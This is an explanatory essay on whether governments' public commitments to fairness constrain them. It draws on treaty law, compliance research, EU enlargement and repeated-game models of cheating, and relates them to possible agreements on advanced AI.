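# Public Commitments to Fairness and How Governments Negotiate over Advanced AI

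## What would it mean for a commitment to fairness to constrain a government?

In May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to build relations between the United States and China "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In November Xi used almost the same words while calling for coordination on artificial intelligence, as The Straits Times reported in *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

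A public commitment to fairness is a government's open statement that it will deal fairly with another government. It may stand alone in a summit communiqué or introduce a treaty that sets out detailed duties. Political scientists and international lawyers disagree about whether such statements change how governments act. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from using "fairness" and "constrain" loosely, so both words must be defined before any evidence can be assessed.

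A commitment to fairness constrains a government when it makes the government give up something it wanted and could otherwise have taken. Renouncing aircraft carriers does not constrain a poor country that could not have acquired them anyway, nor does promising to sell a harvest constrain a grain exporter that already meant to sell it.

### Fairness in reasoning

Fairness in reasoning means justifying one's demands only with reasons one would also accept from the other side if the two traded positions. Suppose two countries fish the same shrinking stock. The northern government meets this standard if it asks the southern one to cut its catch by a third so that the stock can recover, and accepts the same cut for its own boats. But it would violate the standard by demanding that all southern boats stay in port while its own keep fishing because its coastal towns need the income. The south has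 coastal towns too, and the north would never accept their income as a reason for southern boats to fish alone.

Meeting this standard does not require identical treatment. If the northern towns had no other livelihood and the southern towns did, the north could ask for a larger share, as long as it would grant the south the same if their positions were reversed. A government can abuse this by describing its own situation so narrowly that no other country could ever fit the description, then agreeing to the reversed case because it will never arise. The standard therefore requires governments to be honest about which circumstances matter. Fair dealing means negotiating in line with this standard by making honest statements, applying the same rules to everyone and keeping promises.

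The idea draws on the philosophers John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and T. M. Scanlon, who asked what principles nobody could reasonably reject. In *Getting to Fairness*, Albin describes a later theory that builds on both and defines justice as whatever parties could freely agree on if all were equally well placed to refuse. In *Justice, Fairness and Negotiation*, Albin doubts that Rawls's device can describe actual diplomacy, because real delegations know whom they represent. Role reversal only requires delegations to imagine themselves in the other side's position.

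### Fair process and fair shares

Procedural fairness concerns how a negotiation runs: who has a seat, how open the talks are, and whether the parties are treated fairly and decide voluntarily. Distributive fairness concerns what each side gets. A small state can receive a full and courteous hearing and still agree to give up most of what it wanted, and a mediator can impose a generous division on people who had no say in it.

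Four standards dominate arguments over shares, and they can lead to quite different divisions. Suppose two countries must raise $100 million to clean a lake they share. The first has an economy four times the size of the second's. The second caused 70 percent of the pollution, and many of its people lack basic necessities.

- Equality splits the bill at $50 million each.
- Proportion, measured by ability to pay, charges the first country $80 million and the second $20 million.
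- Compensation makes good the harm one party has done to another, so the first pays $30 million and the second $70 million.
- Need looks at who lacks the basics, whatever the cause, and could leave the first country with the whole bill.

The richer government will prefer a division based on compensation and the poorer one a division based on need, and each could sincerely defend its choice even if their positions were reversed. Fairness in reasoning therefore rules out some arguments but leaves more than one possible division, and bargaining power can still determine which one the governments adopt.

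Parties that agree on a standard of fairness must still decide what it applies to. Zartman, in *Justice in Negotiation*, gives the example of rivals who want equality in arms and must choose which weapons to count. Even if they count only one weapon, they can apply equality in two ways. If one side has 1,000 missiles and the other 600, a common ceiling of 500 requires the first side to give up 500 missiles and the second 100, while halving both arsenals leaves them with 500 and 300. Both formulas treat the sides "equally", but only the ceiling produces parity, meaning equal limits or equal forces. American and Soviet negotiators used both kinds of formula during the Cold War, according to Albin.

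Successful agreements often mix the standards. Albin finds all four in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It tied each country's cuts to its 1986 emissions (proportion), offered developing countries money and technical help (compensation), exempted them from the cuts for ten years (need) and made equal sharing of the costs a long-term goal.

### Reciprocity and good faith

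Reciprocity means answering concessions with concessions and breaches with breaches. Delegates tend to regard it as essential to fairness, Albin reports, though they adjust for differences in resources, and some philosophers object that it abandons anyone who has nothing to offer in return. A government can also reciprocate without considering fairness. It may lower or raise a tariff because its partner did, without asking whether either tariff was justified. Peeler (2018), in *Trump, Reciprocity, and the Liberal International Order*, separates the reciprocal commitments that states write into treaties from strategic reciprocity, a policy tool that a state can use whatever the law requires. A government that keeps its word only as long as the other side does may be practising only strategic reciprocity, in which case its good record is poor evidence that it is committed to fairness.

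Good faith is a legal duty to negotiate and carry out agreements honestly, with the aim of reaching the stated result. For existing agreements, the main source is Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, under which a treaty in force binds its parties and "must be performed by them in good faith". Article 31 requires treaties to be interpreted in good faith too. Some treaties also impose a separate duty to negotiate in good faith.

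Article 26 requires governments to carry out a treaty in good faith, whether or not its terms are fair. The convention allows a treaty to be struck down for error, fraud, corruption or coercion, among other grounds, but not for lopsided terms. A government can therefore carry out a grossly unequal treaty in good faith. On the Hobbesian view that Albin sets out, this is not unjust, because justice consists in keeping agreements and there is no separate standard of fairness to judge them by. Albin objects on practical grounds, because parties rarely separate the duty to comply from the terms or from how they reached them, and a deal that looks illegitimate runs a considerable risk of non-compliance.

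### Declarations, political agreements and treaties

A declaration announces an aim or an attitude. A political agreement contains commitments that governments expect one another to keep but have chosen not to make legally binding. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Whether a document is a treaty therefore doesn't depend on whether it is called a memorandum or an agreement.

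Binding and non-binding agreements are hard enough to tell apart that the United Nations' expert body on international law has taken up the task. The International Law Commission (2025) recorded the distinction as the first substantive issue in its work on non-binding agreements, and in June 2026 Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions that the commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted. ICLRC explains that the purpose is to help states tell the two apart, not to turn political agreements into law.

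How demanding a promise is depends only partly on its legal form. The political scientist Beth Simmons notes that even within a treaty, "must" creates a stricter obligation than "should". The legal scholar Andrew Guzman lists three choices that give states more to lose from a violation: making the agreement a treaty, requiring the parties to submit disputes for settlement, and monitoring conduct. States routinely leave these out. A bare declaration of fairness has none of them, and unless the parties have worked out what fair dealing requires in a particular case, each can deny that it has broken the commitment.

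### A four-part test

Four conditions, taken together, would show that a commitment to fairness constrained a government:

1. The government made the commitment.
2. Its interest then pointed the other way.
3. It acted on the commitment.
4. Neither power, inspection nor fear of retaliation explains why.

The second condition rules out most of the historical record. *On Compliance* (1993), by the Harvard law professor Abram Chayes and the former Under Secretary of the US Air Force Antonia Handler Chayes, cites a count of 10,189 treaties and international agreements that the United States made between 1789 and 1979. A note in the paper reports that the political scientist Robert Keohane searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and compliance was seriously in doubt. The two counts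 measure different things and do not yield a rate, but they suggest that such cases are rare.

Only conduct counts as evidence for the third condition, because negotiators can invoke justice "perfectly insincerely", in Zartman's phrase, to disguise injustice. Zartman also insists on evidence of a shared sense of justice that is separate from the final agreement; otherwise the agreement is treated as proof of its own cause. Similarly, a kept promise does not by itself show that the commitment constrained the government.

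The fourth condition concerns rival explanations, such as that a stronger state forced the outcome or that inspectors would have caught any cheating. Fear of retaliation is harder to rule out because states can fear punishment that no clause provides for. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points to evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union complied with some arms agreements partly because each expected punishment after a dramatic breach, even though the agreements had no formal enforcement provisions.

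A government may keep a commitment because breaking it would damage its credibility with voters or foreign partners. Such a case passes the test, because the damage would result from the government going back on its word. The border between this kind of pressure and retaliation is blurred, however. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the treaty that limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. If the Soviet Union had built such a system without a treaty, the United States would have answered with a suitable military or political move. Building it in violation of the treaty would have provoked hostility across the board. The promise made the feared retaliation worse, yet the fourth condition excludes the case. The test is strict in this respect, and failing it does not prove that a commitment had no effect.

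### What compliance proves

How often governments keep their agreements is a misleading measure of whether those agreements constrain them. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates the problem with a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so the board member concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating ones they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may mean only that they promised what they already intended to do.

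The count leaves out what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, some famous agreements look shallow. The first American-Soviet agreement limiting strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none, and its successor allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Montreal Protocol also looks shallow, since most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and Downs and colleagues cite research concluding that it codified reductions polluters were ready to make anyway. If so, a treaty can satisfy all four standards of fair division and still require little sacrifice.

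Their explanation is that deeper agreements create stronger temptations to cheat. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 percent survives if each violation brings two periods of punishment, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent. The violator only has to lose at least as much as it would gain by cheating, whether or not the punishment matches the offence, and so "fairness and justice must take a back seat to the correct disincentive". That conclusion follows from the model's assumption that governments care only about their own payoffs. The model shows that enforcement could explain cooperation without fairness, but not that fairness has no influence on real governments.

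Downs and colleagues were arguing against a school of thought led in part by Chayes and Chayes, whose earlier article already contains much of the answer to them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone can measure compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a percentage. For the same reason, they deny that anyone can prove that states keep agreements only when it suits them. They accept that states need not sign treaties that go against their interests but, unlike the sceptics, they do not treat those interests as fixed. Years of argument among ministries, legislators and foreign delegations can change what a government thinks it wants. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it as routine, and anyone who proposes an outright violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion".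 Other governments have also come to expect compliance, which affects the decision even of a government that has begun to regret signing.

Their strongest evidence, which they acknowledge is circumstantial, is the care that governments take over treaty language. Nobody would haggle for years over words that bind no one. This establishes that governments expect commitments to matter, but not whether they expect to feel an obligation or only to face angry partners. The fourth condition depends on that difference.

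The two camps disagree less about shallow treaties than they first appear to. Chayes and Chayes concede that doubts about compliance can push negotiators toward looser terms, but argue that a loose agreement may be the start of more serious effort. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, strengthened it in London in 1990. Downs and colleagues would want to know what enforcement came with the stricter rules, which can't be learned from a count of how often states comply.

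The claim about changing interests raises a difficulty for the four-part test. If negotiation persuades a government to want less, complying no longer conflicts with its interest by the time compliance is due, so the second condition fails. The commitment may still have constrained the government earlier, but the only evidence would be a demand that the government softened or dropped after having to defend it.

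## Can having to give fair reasons change what a government demands?

A government that has to defend a demand in front of others may end up asking for less, either because it comes to see the demand as unfair or because it can't defend it without embarrassment. If it was only avoiding embarrassment, it may go back to the larger demand when nobody is watching, whereas a government that has changed its mind will probably keep to the smaller one.

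### Selfish speakers and impartial arguments

The social theorist Jon Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French translation of a 1995 essay, asks why a selfish negotiator would appeal to principles at all. He distinguishes arguing, in which people offer reasons they claim are valid, from bargaining, in which they exchange threats and promises that have to be credible. He assumes that everyone is rational and cares only about their own interest or their group's. He admits that this is unrealistic, but it sharpens the question, because such people could simply threaten one another or call a vote.

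Elster finds several reasons for self-interested negotiators to argue from principle. A speaker who seems to stand on principle looks unlikely to back down, so others may give way, which helps anyone with few threats to make. Some members of an assembly usually have nothing at stake, and an impartial case may win them over even if they know whom it serves. Open appeals to self-interest may also bring disapproval. And a principled reason lets the losing side accept defeat without the humiliation that might have driven it to wreck the deal. All of this depends on some people caring about impartiality for its own sake, since there would be no point in faking a motive that nobody had. Elster thinks a few such people may lead many others to imitate them, though he calls this speculation.

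The selfish speaker therefore looks for a general principle that supports what he or she already wants. In *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997), Elster names two constraints on this choice. Under the consistency constraint, speakers are worse off if others catch them using one principle today and a conflicting one tomorrow. Under the imperfection constraint, they are worse off if the principle is too blatantly self-serving.

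The second pressure can change the demand itself. Suppose rich people want a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else. They can say that everyone will benefit in the end, but the argument suits them so well that it invites suspicion. Elster suggests they would do better to propose a cut that covers some of the wealthy and some of the less well-off. They are as selfish as before, but they ask for less and other people get a share. Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy" and expects it to produce fairer decisions, on average, than open bargaining does.

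Elster's evidence comes largely from two assemblies that wrote constitutions, the Federal Convention in Philadelphia in 1787 and the Constituent Assembly in France from 1789 to 1791. In Philadelphia, James Madison defended strict property qualifications for the Senate on the ground that they would protect the people against themselves, rather than the rich against the people. Elster finds this argument suspect because the qualifications fit the interests of property owners too neatly. A literacy requirement is a more presentable substitute because some poor people can read, so it fits those interests less neatly. But a watered-down version of a selfish demand can still be ugly, and at various times Americans used literacy tests to keep Black people and Catholics out of politics.

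In a more encouraging case from the convention, some delegates openly tried to make the constitution favour the original states over those that would join later. They lost to delegates who argued that a state's influence should not depend on when it joined. The future states had no one there to make threats for them, so their own bargaining power cannot explain the result.

The main weakness in Elster's mechanism is that principles are easy to find. In the dispute over the Senate, delegates who wanted seats in proportion to population appealed to the equal treatment of individuals, while those who wanted the same number for every state appealed to the equal treatment of states. Both appeals were impartial. In wage bargaining, Elster writes in a note to *Alchemies of the Mind*, the number of plausible-sounding norms is "well into three figures", and only an unlucky or inept group would fail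 to find one that justified a larger share. The two constraints may trim a government's demand and stop it from switching principles halfway through, but they do little to determine which principle it picks at the start.

Rewording a demand does not always moderate it. When Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the convention that the small states would find a foreign ally if the large ones dissolved the confederation, at least one other delegate took this as a threat. Five days later Bedford explained that he had only been describing what foreign powers would do, which kept up the pressure while appearing to state a fact. Elster sees no reason to expect fairer results when speakers recast threats as warnings.

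### Changing a negotiator's mind

The political scientist Thomas Risse is more hopeful. He draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a speaker seeking understanding makes three claims that a listener can challenge: that a statement is true, that it is morally right and that the speaker means it. In *Let's Argue!* (2000), Risse presents arguing as a third way of acting in world politics, alongside calculating one's advantage and following norms. Negotiators who argue in this sense are prepared to drop a demand if the other side has the better case, rather than only looking for reasons to support it.

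Reasoning with each other requires governments to be open to persuasion. They also need what Habermas calls a common lifeworld, a stock of shared experience and norms to which both sides can appeal, and they must recognise each other as equals, so that rank and power do not decide whose reasons count. Governments that distrust each other enough to need an agreement will often fall short on all three.

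Two German scholars of international relations, Nicole Deitelhoff and Harald Müller, were among those who looked for such persuasion in real negotiations. Almost all negotiations turned out to mix arguing with bargaining. In *Reden ist (immer noch) nicht billig* (2017), which looks back on more than twenty years of debate, Risse describes the two as ends of a continuum and adopts Deitelhoff's phrase "islands of persuasion" for what lies between. He warns that counting statements of each type is misleading, because negotiators almost always give reasons more often than they make threats, yet one well-placed threat can achieve more than a hundred clever arguments. Researchers therefore began to study the settings in which arguments succeed, especially the design of institutions. Müller points to the influence of the Marshall Islands on the Paris climate agreement as a sign that a very small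 state can gain from the right setting.

Risse's example from great-power diplomacy is the Washington summit of 1990, where the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted that a reunited Germany could belong to NATO, the Western military alliance. The Americans argued that the Helsinki accords, which the Soviet Union had signed in 1975, let every state choose its own alliances. Risse takes the case to show that an argument can persuade even during hard bargaining. Gorbachev may well have found the argument convincing, but his country was also short of money and losing its hold on eastern Europe, so he might have given way whatever the arguments were. The case therefore fails the fourth condition of the test for constraint, which requires ruling out power as the explanation.

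### Leaving the other side without an acceptable answer

A government can also win an argument without convincing anyone, by leaving the other side with no reply that the audience would accept. The political scientists Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson call this rhetorical coercion. Rhetorical entrapment works similarly but relies on the opponent's own record. Once a government has publicly invoked a principle, others hold it to that principle, and it would lose credibility by backing out. Scholars have applied the idea to disputes as different as human rights and access to patented medicines. Its best-known case is the European Union's decision to admit formerly communist countries. Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) traces that decision from the first requests to the opening of accession talks in March 1998.

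Only three of the twelve countries in what was then the European Community, Britain, Denmark and Germany, favoured an early and firm promise of membership. The other nine, whom Schimmelfennig calls the "brakemen", tried to put it off. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland drew heavily on the common budget and stood to lose money to poorer newcomers. The candidates' economic output was only 3 percent of the existing members', but they had 44 percent as much productive farmland, and without reform the budget would have had to grow by between a fifth and two-thirds. France had reason to fear that the new members would side with Germany.

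The candidates had little to bargain with. Trade with the Union made up roughly 40 to 65 percent of most candidates' total trade, but no more than about 5 percent of the members' external trade, on average, was with the candidates. Germany and Britain could not credibly threaten to build a rival bloc because they had too much at stake in the existing one. The first deals largely reflected this imbalance. From December 1991 the Community signed association agreements that opened its market to industrial goods but made exceptions for farm products, textiles, coal, iron and steel, the goods in which the candidates could compete. The agreements described membership as the candidates' goal but avoided saying that the Community shared it.

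But the members had been making promises for decades. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community in 1958 called on other European peoples who shared its ideals to join in, and gave any European state the right to apply. During the Cold War the members could make this offer without consequence, because the countries behind the Iron Curtain could not accept it. In December 1989, with communist governments falling, the members' leaders declared that they still aimed to overcome the division of Europe. The new governments in the east took this as a promise of membership, although the declaration did not mention membership.

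They then compared the Community's conduct with its speeches. They also demanded equal treatment, an argument close to fairness in reasoning. The Community had put a clause about future membership into its agreements with Greece and Turkey in the 1960s, and it had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons despite their economic problems. They asked why Hungary should face a harder test. Supporters inside the Community joined in. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, told members: "It's no good making fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and then opposing trade concessions on Monday.

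The reluctant governments had three possible arguments, and Schimmelfennig explains why each was weak. Rejecting the principle of a Europe open to all its democracies would have meant denying the basis of their own membership. Attacking the other side's sincerity might have worked against Britain, which many suspected of wanting a larger Community in order to loosen it, but hardly against Václav Havel, the former dissident who had become Czech president. The argument that the candidates were not ready was true, but nobody was proposing to admit them at once. The most common objection was that enlargement would hinder closer integration, but Germany and the Commission could answer that they had always wanted both.

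So the nine made concessions in small steps. France is the clearest example. According to an adviser's memoirs, President François Mitterrand felt that resisting put him in a morally awkward position. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that supported their hopes of joining, but it kept obstructing any commitment by the Community as a whole. Hungary's prime minister promptly announced, "I have confidence in the French President's word", which made the obstruction more embarrassing. In June 1993 all the members agreed in Copenhagen that the associated countries "shall become members of the European Union". In December 1995 they asked the Commission to speed up its assessments of the candidates, and in March 1998 they began detailed talks with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia.

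The case fits the four-part test well. The members had made the commitment, nine of them had reasons to avoid it, and they acted on it anyway. Power does not easily explain the outcome, because the balance of trade never shifted and nobody bought off the reluctant governments. They agreed to open talks before anyone could calculate what the necessary reforms would cost them.

There are several reasons for caution, though. Each step required little of the members when they took it, and the burdens of enlargement lay years away. Opening talks did not oblige anyone to finish them, and every member kept a veto over the final treaties, although eight of the ten candidates did join in 2004 and the other two in 2007. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, note that some scholars reject Schimmelfennig's premise that self-interest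 alone would have stopped at association. The reluctant governments also fought hard over anything that would affect them immediately. At several summits they barely discussed the goal of membership, while minor trade concessions proved very difficult to negotiate. The principle settled whether the candidates could join but left the terms largely to bargaining.

An episode from 1997 in the same process illustrates Elster's imperfection constraint. The Commission had proposed starting talks with only five countries, mostly in central Europe. Italy wanted Bulgaria and Romania included, and Denmark and Sweden wanted the Baltic states. The three governments called for opening talks with all ten candidates instead of arguing for their own favourites, saying that Europe should not be divided by a new line. This demand went further than any of them needed, but it was much harder to dismiss as special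 pleading. The Union partly agreed, formally opening the accession process for all ten but beginning detailed talks with only the five.

It is less certain that entrapment still works. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Leuffen and colleagues brought together six scholars to reassess the idea and found strong overall support for it. Ukraine applied to join the Union five days after the invasion began, and its supporters argued that a country fighting for European values had earned a place. It became a candidate within four months. But the invasion also gave members a security reason to want Ukraine on their side, so principle is harder to separate from interest here than in the earlier case. One contributor, Sandra Lavenex, points out that the same governments profess human rights while keeping non-European refugees out. Schimmelfennig's theory partly explains this, since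 he expects shaming to work best on questions that define a community, such as who may belong to it.

### Hanrieder's objection

All of these accounts make claims about why governments gave way, and motives are hard to observe. Hanrieder (2011), in *The false promise of the better argument*, argues that nobody can observe real persuasion or know that it has happened. A scholar who reports that the better argument won must therefore have decided which argument was better, and may call the same kind of concession persuasion or manipulation depending on whether they like the reason behind it. Hanrieder thinks that tests that look objective, such as whether a reason could apply to everyone, only disguise the scholar's moral judgement. She had already warned, in *Moralische Argumente in den Internationalen Beziehungen* (2008), that mixing moral theory with the explanation of behaviour can distort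 the analysis. In 2011 she also objected that scholars had begun to treat moral debate as a way to make governments comply with norms fixed in advance, when it should be an open dispute about which norms to have.

The role-reversal test can show that a demand was unfair, but not that a government dropped the demand for that reason.

The objection weakens Risse's account most. Gorbachev may have been persuaded or cornered, and the record of what he said fits both. If a government kept to a smaller demand after it no longer had an audience and the balance of power had shifted in its favor, persuasion would become the more likely explanation. That would still be an inference, and such cases are rare.

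Elster starts by assuming that nobody is sincere, which is also a claim about motives. Eriksen (2009), in *Explicating Social Action*, objects that bargaining is as hard to identify as arguing, so scholars are not entitled to treat self-interest as the default. Many property owners of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries probably believed that owning property gave people the independence they needed to vote responsibly. Elster attributes the case for literacy tests to prejudice or group interest, and Eriksen replies that people who speak from prejudice mean what they say, so they are not speaking strategically. Elster's two constraints can survive this criticism, because an inconsistent or suspiciously convenient argument makes a speaker less credible whether or not the speaker believes it. An observer needs independent evidence of what the speaker stood to gain, to compare with what the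 speaker asked for.

Schimmelfennig infers what governments wanted from geography, trade and budgets, and checks this against positions that most of them had taken before 1993. He does not need to know whether any government was sincere, because he expects a public commitment to put the same pressure on it either way. He predicts that opponents will stop objecting openly, but governments keep quiet for many reasons, including the expectation that nothing will come of the plan. He concedes that he has no direct evidence that worries about credibility drove the decision.

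Hanrieder's objection also applies here in a milder form, since someone has to judge which answers the audience would have accepted. An analyst can reduce the problem by looking at the answers that governments tried and then abandoned. In 1997, for example, Belgium, France and Italy declared that the Union must reform its institutions before it enlarged. They took care to deny that they wanted to block enlargement, and other governments hesitated to sign for fear of appearing to oppose the candidates. Explanations based on entrapment and coercion therefore withstand the objection better than those based on persuasion, mainly because they assume less about what people think.

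### Audiences, standards and secrecy

The pressure on both Elster's hypocrites and Schimmelfennig's brakemen depends on an audience whose good opinion they want. In the enlargement case, that audience was other governments and the Community's own institutions, with whom each member wanted to keep its standing. Voters did not play this role, because public support for admitting the eastern countries was low and no government risked losing an election by opposing it. How much a lost reputation harms a government, at home or abroad, varies a great deal from case to case.

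The audience also needs a standard to judge by. Risse's negotiators, too, need shared norms to appeal to. For entrapment, the standard must be fairly precise, because a government could reinterpret a vague one. The Community had written membership rules and had applied them to earlier candidates, so anyone could compare Hungary's treatment with Spain's.

Secrecy can make persuasion easier, but it can also make it easier to drop the pretence of principle. The Philadelphia convention met behind closed doors, and Madison later defended this by arguing that members who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to keep their positions, while in private they could listen and change their minds. But delegates from the southern states hardly tried to defend slavery on moral grounds. They threatened to leave the Union and warned that their states would not ratify a constitution that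 went against them, and they got their way. Elster suspects that a public debate might have forced them to be more restrained.

Publicity also brought dangers in France's Constituent Assembly. Spectators constantly interrupted, and lists of members who had opposed radical measures circulated in Paris. Speakers competed to be the most radical, and some members voted out of fear for their lives. Elster concludes that, other things being equal, arguing is better than bargaining and private talks are better than public ones. But other things are seldom equal, because people tend to bargain more and argue less in private than in public.

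Entrapment should be weaker in secret talks, and Schimmelfennig has argued that a community's norms have more pull when a decision is more public. Leuffen and colleagues question whether this still holds when publicity stirs up nationalist voters, who may reward a leader for defying the community. Secrecy may matter less when the negotiators already know one another's promises. Few outsiders could hear the many hours of talks before the Copenhagen summit, but the other members had heard the reluctant governments' speeches, and those governments never disputed the goal of enlargement. Two governments that meet alone have no such witnesses, so either can make a demand that it would never defend in public.

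## When does the cost of breaking a promise outweigh the gain?

Even without witnesses, two governments may keep their promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Game theorists study this situation with a puzzle called the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which studied game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the version with prison sentences.

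### Two governments that will meet again

Suppose the two countries that fish the same shrinking stock have promised each other to observe equal catch limits. Each season, each government either keeps to its limit or lets its boats exceed it, and each country's earnings depend on what both governments choose.

| | South keeps its limit | South cheats |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps its limit | 3 each | North 0, South 5 |
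| North cheats | North 5, South 0 | 1 each |

The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives each side a payoff of 3 (R) if both keep their promised limits and 1 (P) if both cheat. If only one side cheats, it gets 5 (T) and the other gets nothing.

If the countries share the water for only one season, the north does better by cheating, whatever the south does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the south keeps its limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the south cheats. The south faces the same choice, so both cheat and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by keeping their limits.

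Now suppose the seasons go on indefinitely. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next season. If d is 0.8, a payoff of 10 next season is worth 8 today, and the same payoff a season later is worth 6.4. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or doubts that the relationship will last, has a low d. Suppose also that each government follows a harsh rule of cooperating until the other cheats, then cheating forever.

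A government that keeps its promise earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. One that cheats earns T once and P ever after, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the promise pays when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives R ≥ T − dT + dP, and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A government that gives next season at least half the weight of this one will keep its limit. If cheating brought in 21 instead of 5, the threshold would be 18/20, or 0.9, and only a very patient government would keep its limit.

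People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the formula predicts. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when the payoffs and the chance of another round made cooperation unsustainable in theory, people cooperated less as they gained experience. Their later survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), reports more cooperation where theory allows it, though people don't always cooperate even then. Two governments can both be patient enough to cooperate and still cheat because each expects the other to.

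### Slow detection and unanswerable leads

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the south finds out after one season. Suppose the north can cheat for k seasons before the south notices and reacts. It then collects T for k rounds before dropping to P, and the same algebra gives

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Because d is less than 1, raising it to a power makes it smaller, so d must be higher to meet the same threshold. If four rounds pass unnoticed, a threshold of 0.5 rises to about 0.84 and one of 0.9 to about 0.97. Nuclear treaties came to depend on inspectors, who help by making k smaller.

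Retaliation also has to leave a cheat worse off than cooperating would. In the fishing example, a cheat ends up with P because the other side can always cheat in return. But suppose that one round of cheating on an arms agreement gives a country a weapon that its rival can never match, so that it earns a larger amount, L, in every later round. Putting L in place of P gives a threshold of (T − R)/(T − L). With T at 5 and L at 2, the threshold is about 0.67. Once L reaches 3, the reward for cooperating, the threshold is 1 and no amount of patience is enough. If L is larger still, patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient government puts more value on the years it will spend in the lead. Any agreement about advanced AI therefore depends heavily on whether AI could provide such a lead.

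In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, two evenly matched states can avoid war by arming until neither could gain enough from a one-round "break out", or surprise build-up, to make an attack worthwhile. This is more likely when military technology favours defence and when neither state puts much value on taking territory. If arming to that level would cost too much, they fight at the outset. So rivals who disarmed too far could make a surprise build-up tempting again, however fair the terms.

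### What the promise adds

Nothing in these calculations depends on a promise. The two governments would fish or overfish for the same reasons if they had never spoken, which is why the four-part test does not count cooperation that rests on fear of retaliation. The promise matters only if breaking it brings some further loss. Call that loss c, and suppose a government pays it once, in the round after it cheats, when others see that it has gone back on its word. Keeping the promise then pays when

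R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d) − dc.

With the large temptation, T is 21, and a government whose d is 0.8 falls short of the threshold of 0.9. Keeping the promise is worth 3/0.2 = 15, while cheating is worth 21 + 4 − 0.8c = 25 − 0.8c. The government will keep its word only if c is at least 12.5, about four times what it earns from a round of cooperation. With the small temptation, c could be zero, because retaliation alone is enough to deter cheating.

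Slow detection makes the required cost much larger. If the same government can cheat for four rounds before anyone notices, it collects 21 in each round and discounts the embarrassment more heavily because it comes later. By the same method, c would have to be about 120, the value of forty rounds of cooperation.

Others must also agree that the government broke its promise, which is less certain with a vague pledge of fairness than with a catch limit. If there is only a one-in-four chance that others will see the act as a breach, the embarrassment must be four times as large to have the same effect, so 12.5 becomes 50. Nobody can measure a real government's c on this scale, but the example shows that breaking a promise can embarrass a government without embarrassing it enough to outweigh the gain.

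### What leaders lose by backing down

Most research on c concerns threats. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for going back on a public commitment. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) traces the theory to a 1994 article by Fearon, which used President John F. Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba as one of its examples. According to the theory, once Kennedy had made the threat in public, retreating would have hurt him politically at home, so the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev should have concluded that Kennedy meant it.

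It is hard to measure from past crises how much leaders lose by backing down, because those who would lose the most tend not to back down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, therefore put experiments inside opinion surveys. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in which their leader either stayed out or made a threat and then backed down. Tomz also varied the other country's military strength, its motives and the interests at stake. Because respondents were randomly assigned a version, the difference in approval between the groups measured the effect of the empty threat. Tomz found that empty threats reduced approval under a wide range of conditions, and that the loss was larger the further the leader had escalated before backing down.

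Researchers repeated the experiment in early 2023 in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 people in each country. Empty threats again hurt leaders in all seven, but on average the effect was about half the size of the original. Takei and colleagues also cite experiments that found audience costs in China and Russia, where leaders do not face regular competitive elections.

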